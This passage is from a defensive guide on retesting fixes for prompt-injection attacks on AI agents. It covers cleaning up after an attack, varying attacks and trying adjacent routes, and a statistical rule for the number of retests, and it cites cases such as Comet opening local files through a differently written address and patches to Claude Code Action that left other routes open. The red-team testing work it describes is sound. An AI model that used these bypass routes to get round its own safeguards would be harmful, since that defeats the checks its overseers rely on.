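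IMDA recommends rebuilding the environment from a clean copy after a successful attack, and checking the agent's memory and connected services. A restart may leave traces even in the model's temporary storage. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which a server kept calculations from a step that the harness had supposedly undone. In 25 of 63 cases, these calculations changed a later decision that the tests were checking, although the request no longer contained the deleted text. Clearing the stored calculations fixed every case.

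### Testing the repair

A retest should begin with the conditions and success criteria from the original report. Qi and colleagues recommend deciding before release which results would block it. This stops a team from lowering its standard after seeing a disappointing result.

1. **Repeat the original case.** Run the attack on both the repaired version and the old one. If it no longer works on the old version, something else has changed, perhaps the model, and a clean result says little about the repair.
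2. **Vary the case.** Change the wording, the language and the place where the hostile text appears. Tell the testers how the repair works so that they can adapt to it. Perplexity's first fix for Comet failed because the agent could still open local files when the address was written differently.
3. **Test adjacent routes.** Look for another tool, account or agent that can produce the same effect. If the repair blocks email, try calendar invitations and shared documents. Novee's attacks on Claude Code Action continued for three rounds because each patch left another route open.
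4. **Confirm that ordinary tasks still work.** Include harmless requests that resemble the attack, such as a colleague's genuine change of address. An agent that rejects every such email is safer but may no longer be worth using.

The number of repetitions depends on how often the original attack worked. The earlier formula, (1 − p)ⁿ, gives the chance that n attempts would all fail even if the repair did nothing and the success rate were still p. To bring that chance below 5%, reviewers need

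n > ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The attack on Ana's agent succeeded in 30% of attempts, so nine clean attempts would be enough. An attack that had worked 5% of the time would need 59.

A repair can pass this test without lowering the rate to zero. If the repair lowered the success rate on Ana's agent from 30% to 5%, there would still be about a 63% chance that all nine attempts would fail. Reviewers who want to rule out a 5% rate need the 59 attempts, whatever the original rate was.

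The team also needs to test the protection directly, by triggering the forbidden action through the harness rather than waiting for the model to request it. IMDA recommends such tests because other system settings can silently prevent a network rule from taking effect. The team should keep the test cases and run them again whenever the model, the harness or the permissions change.
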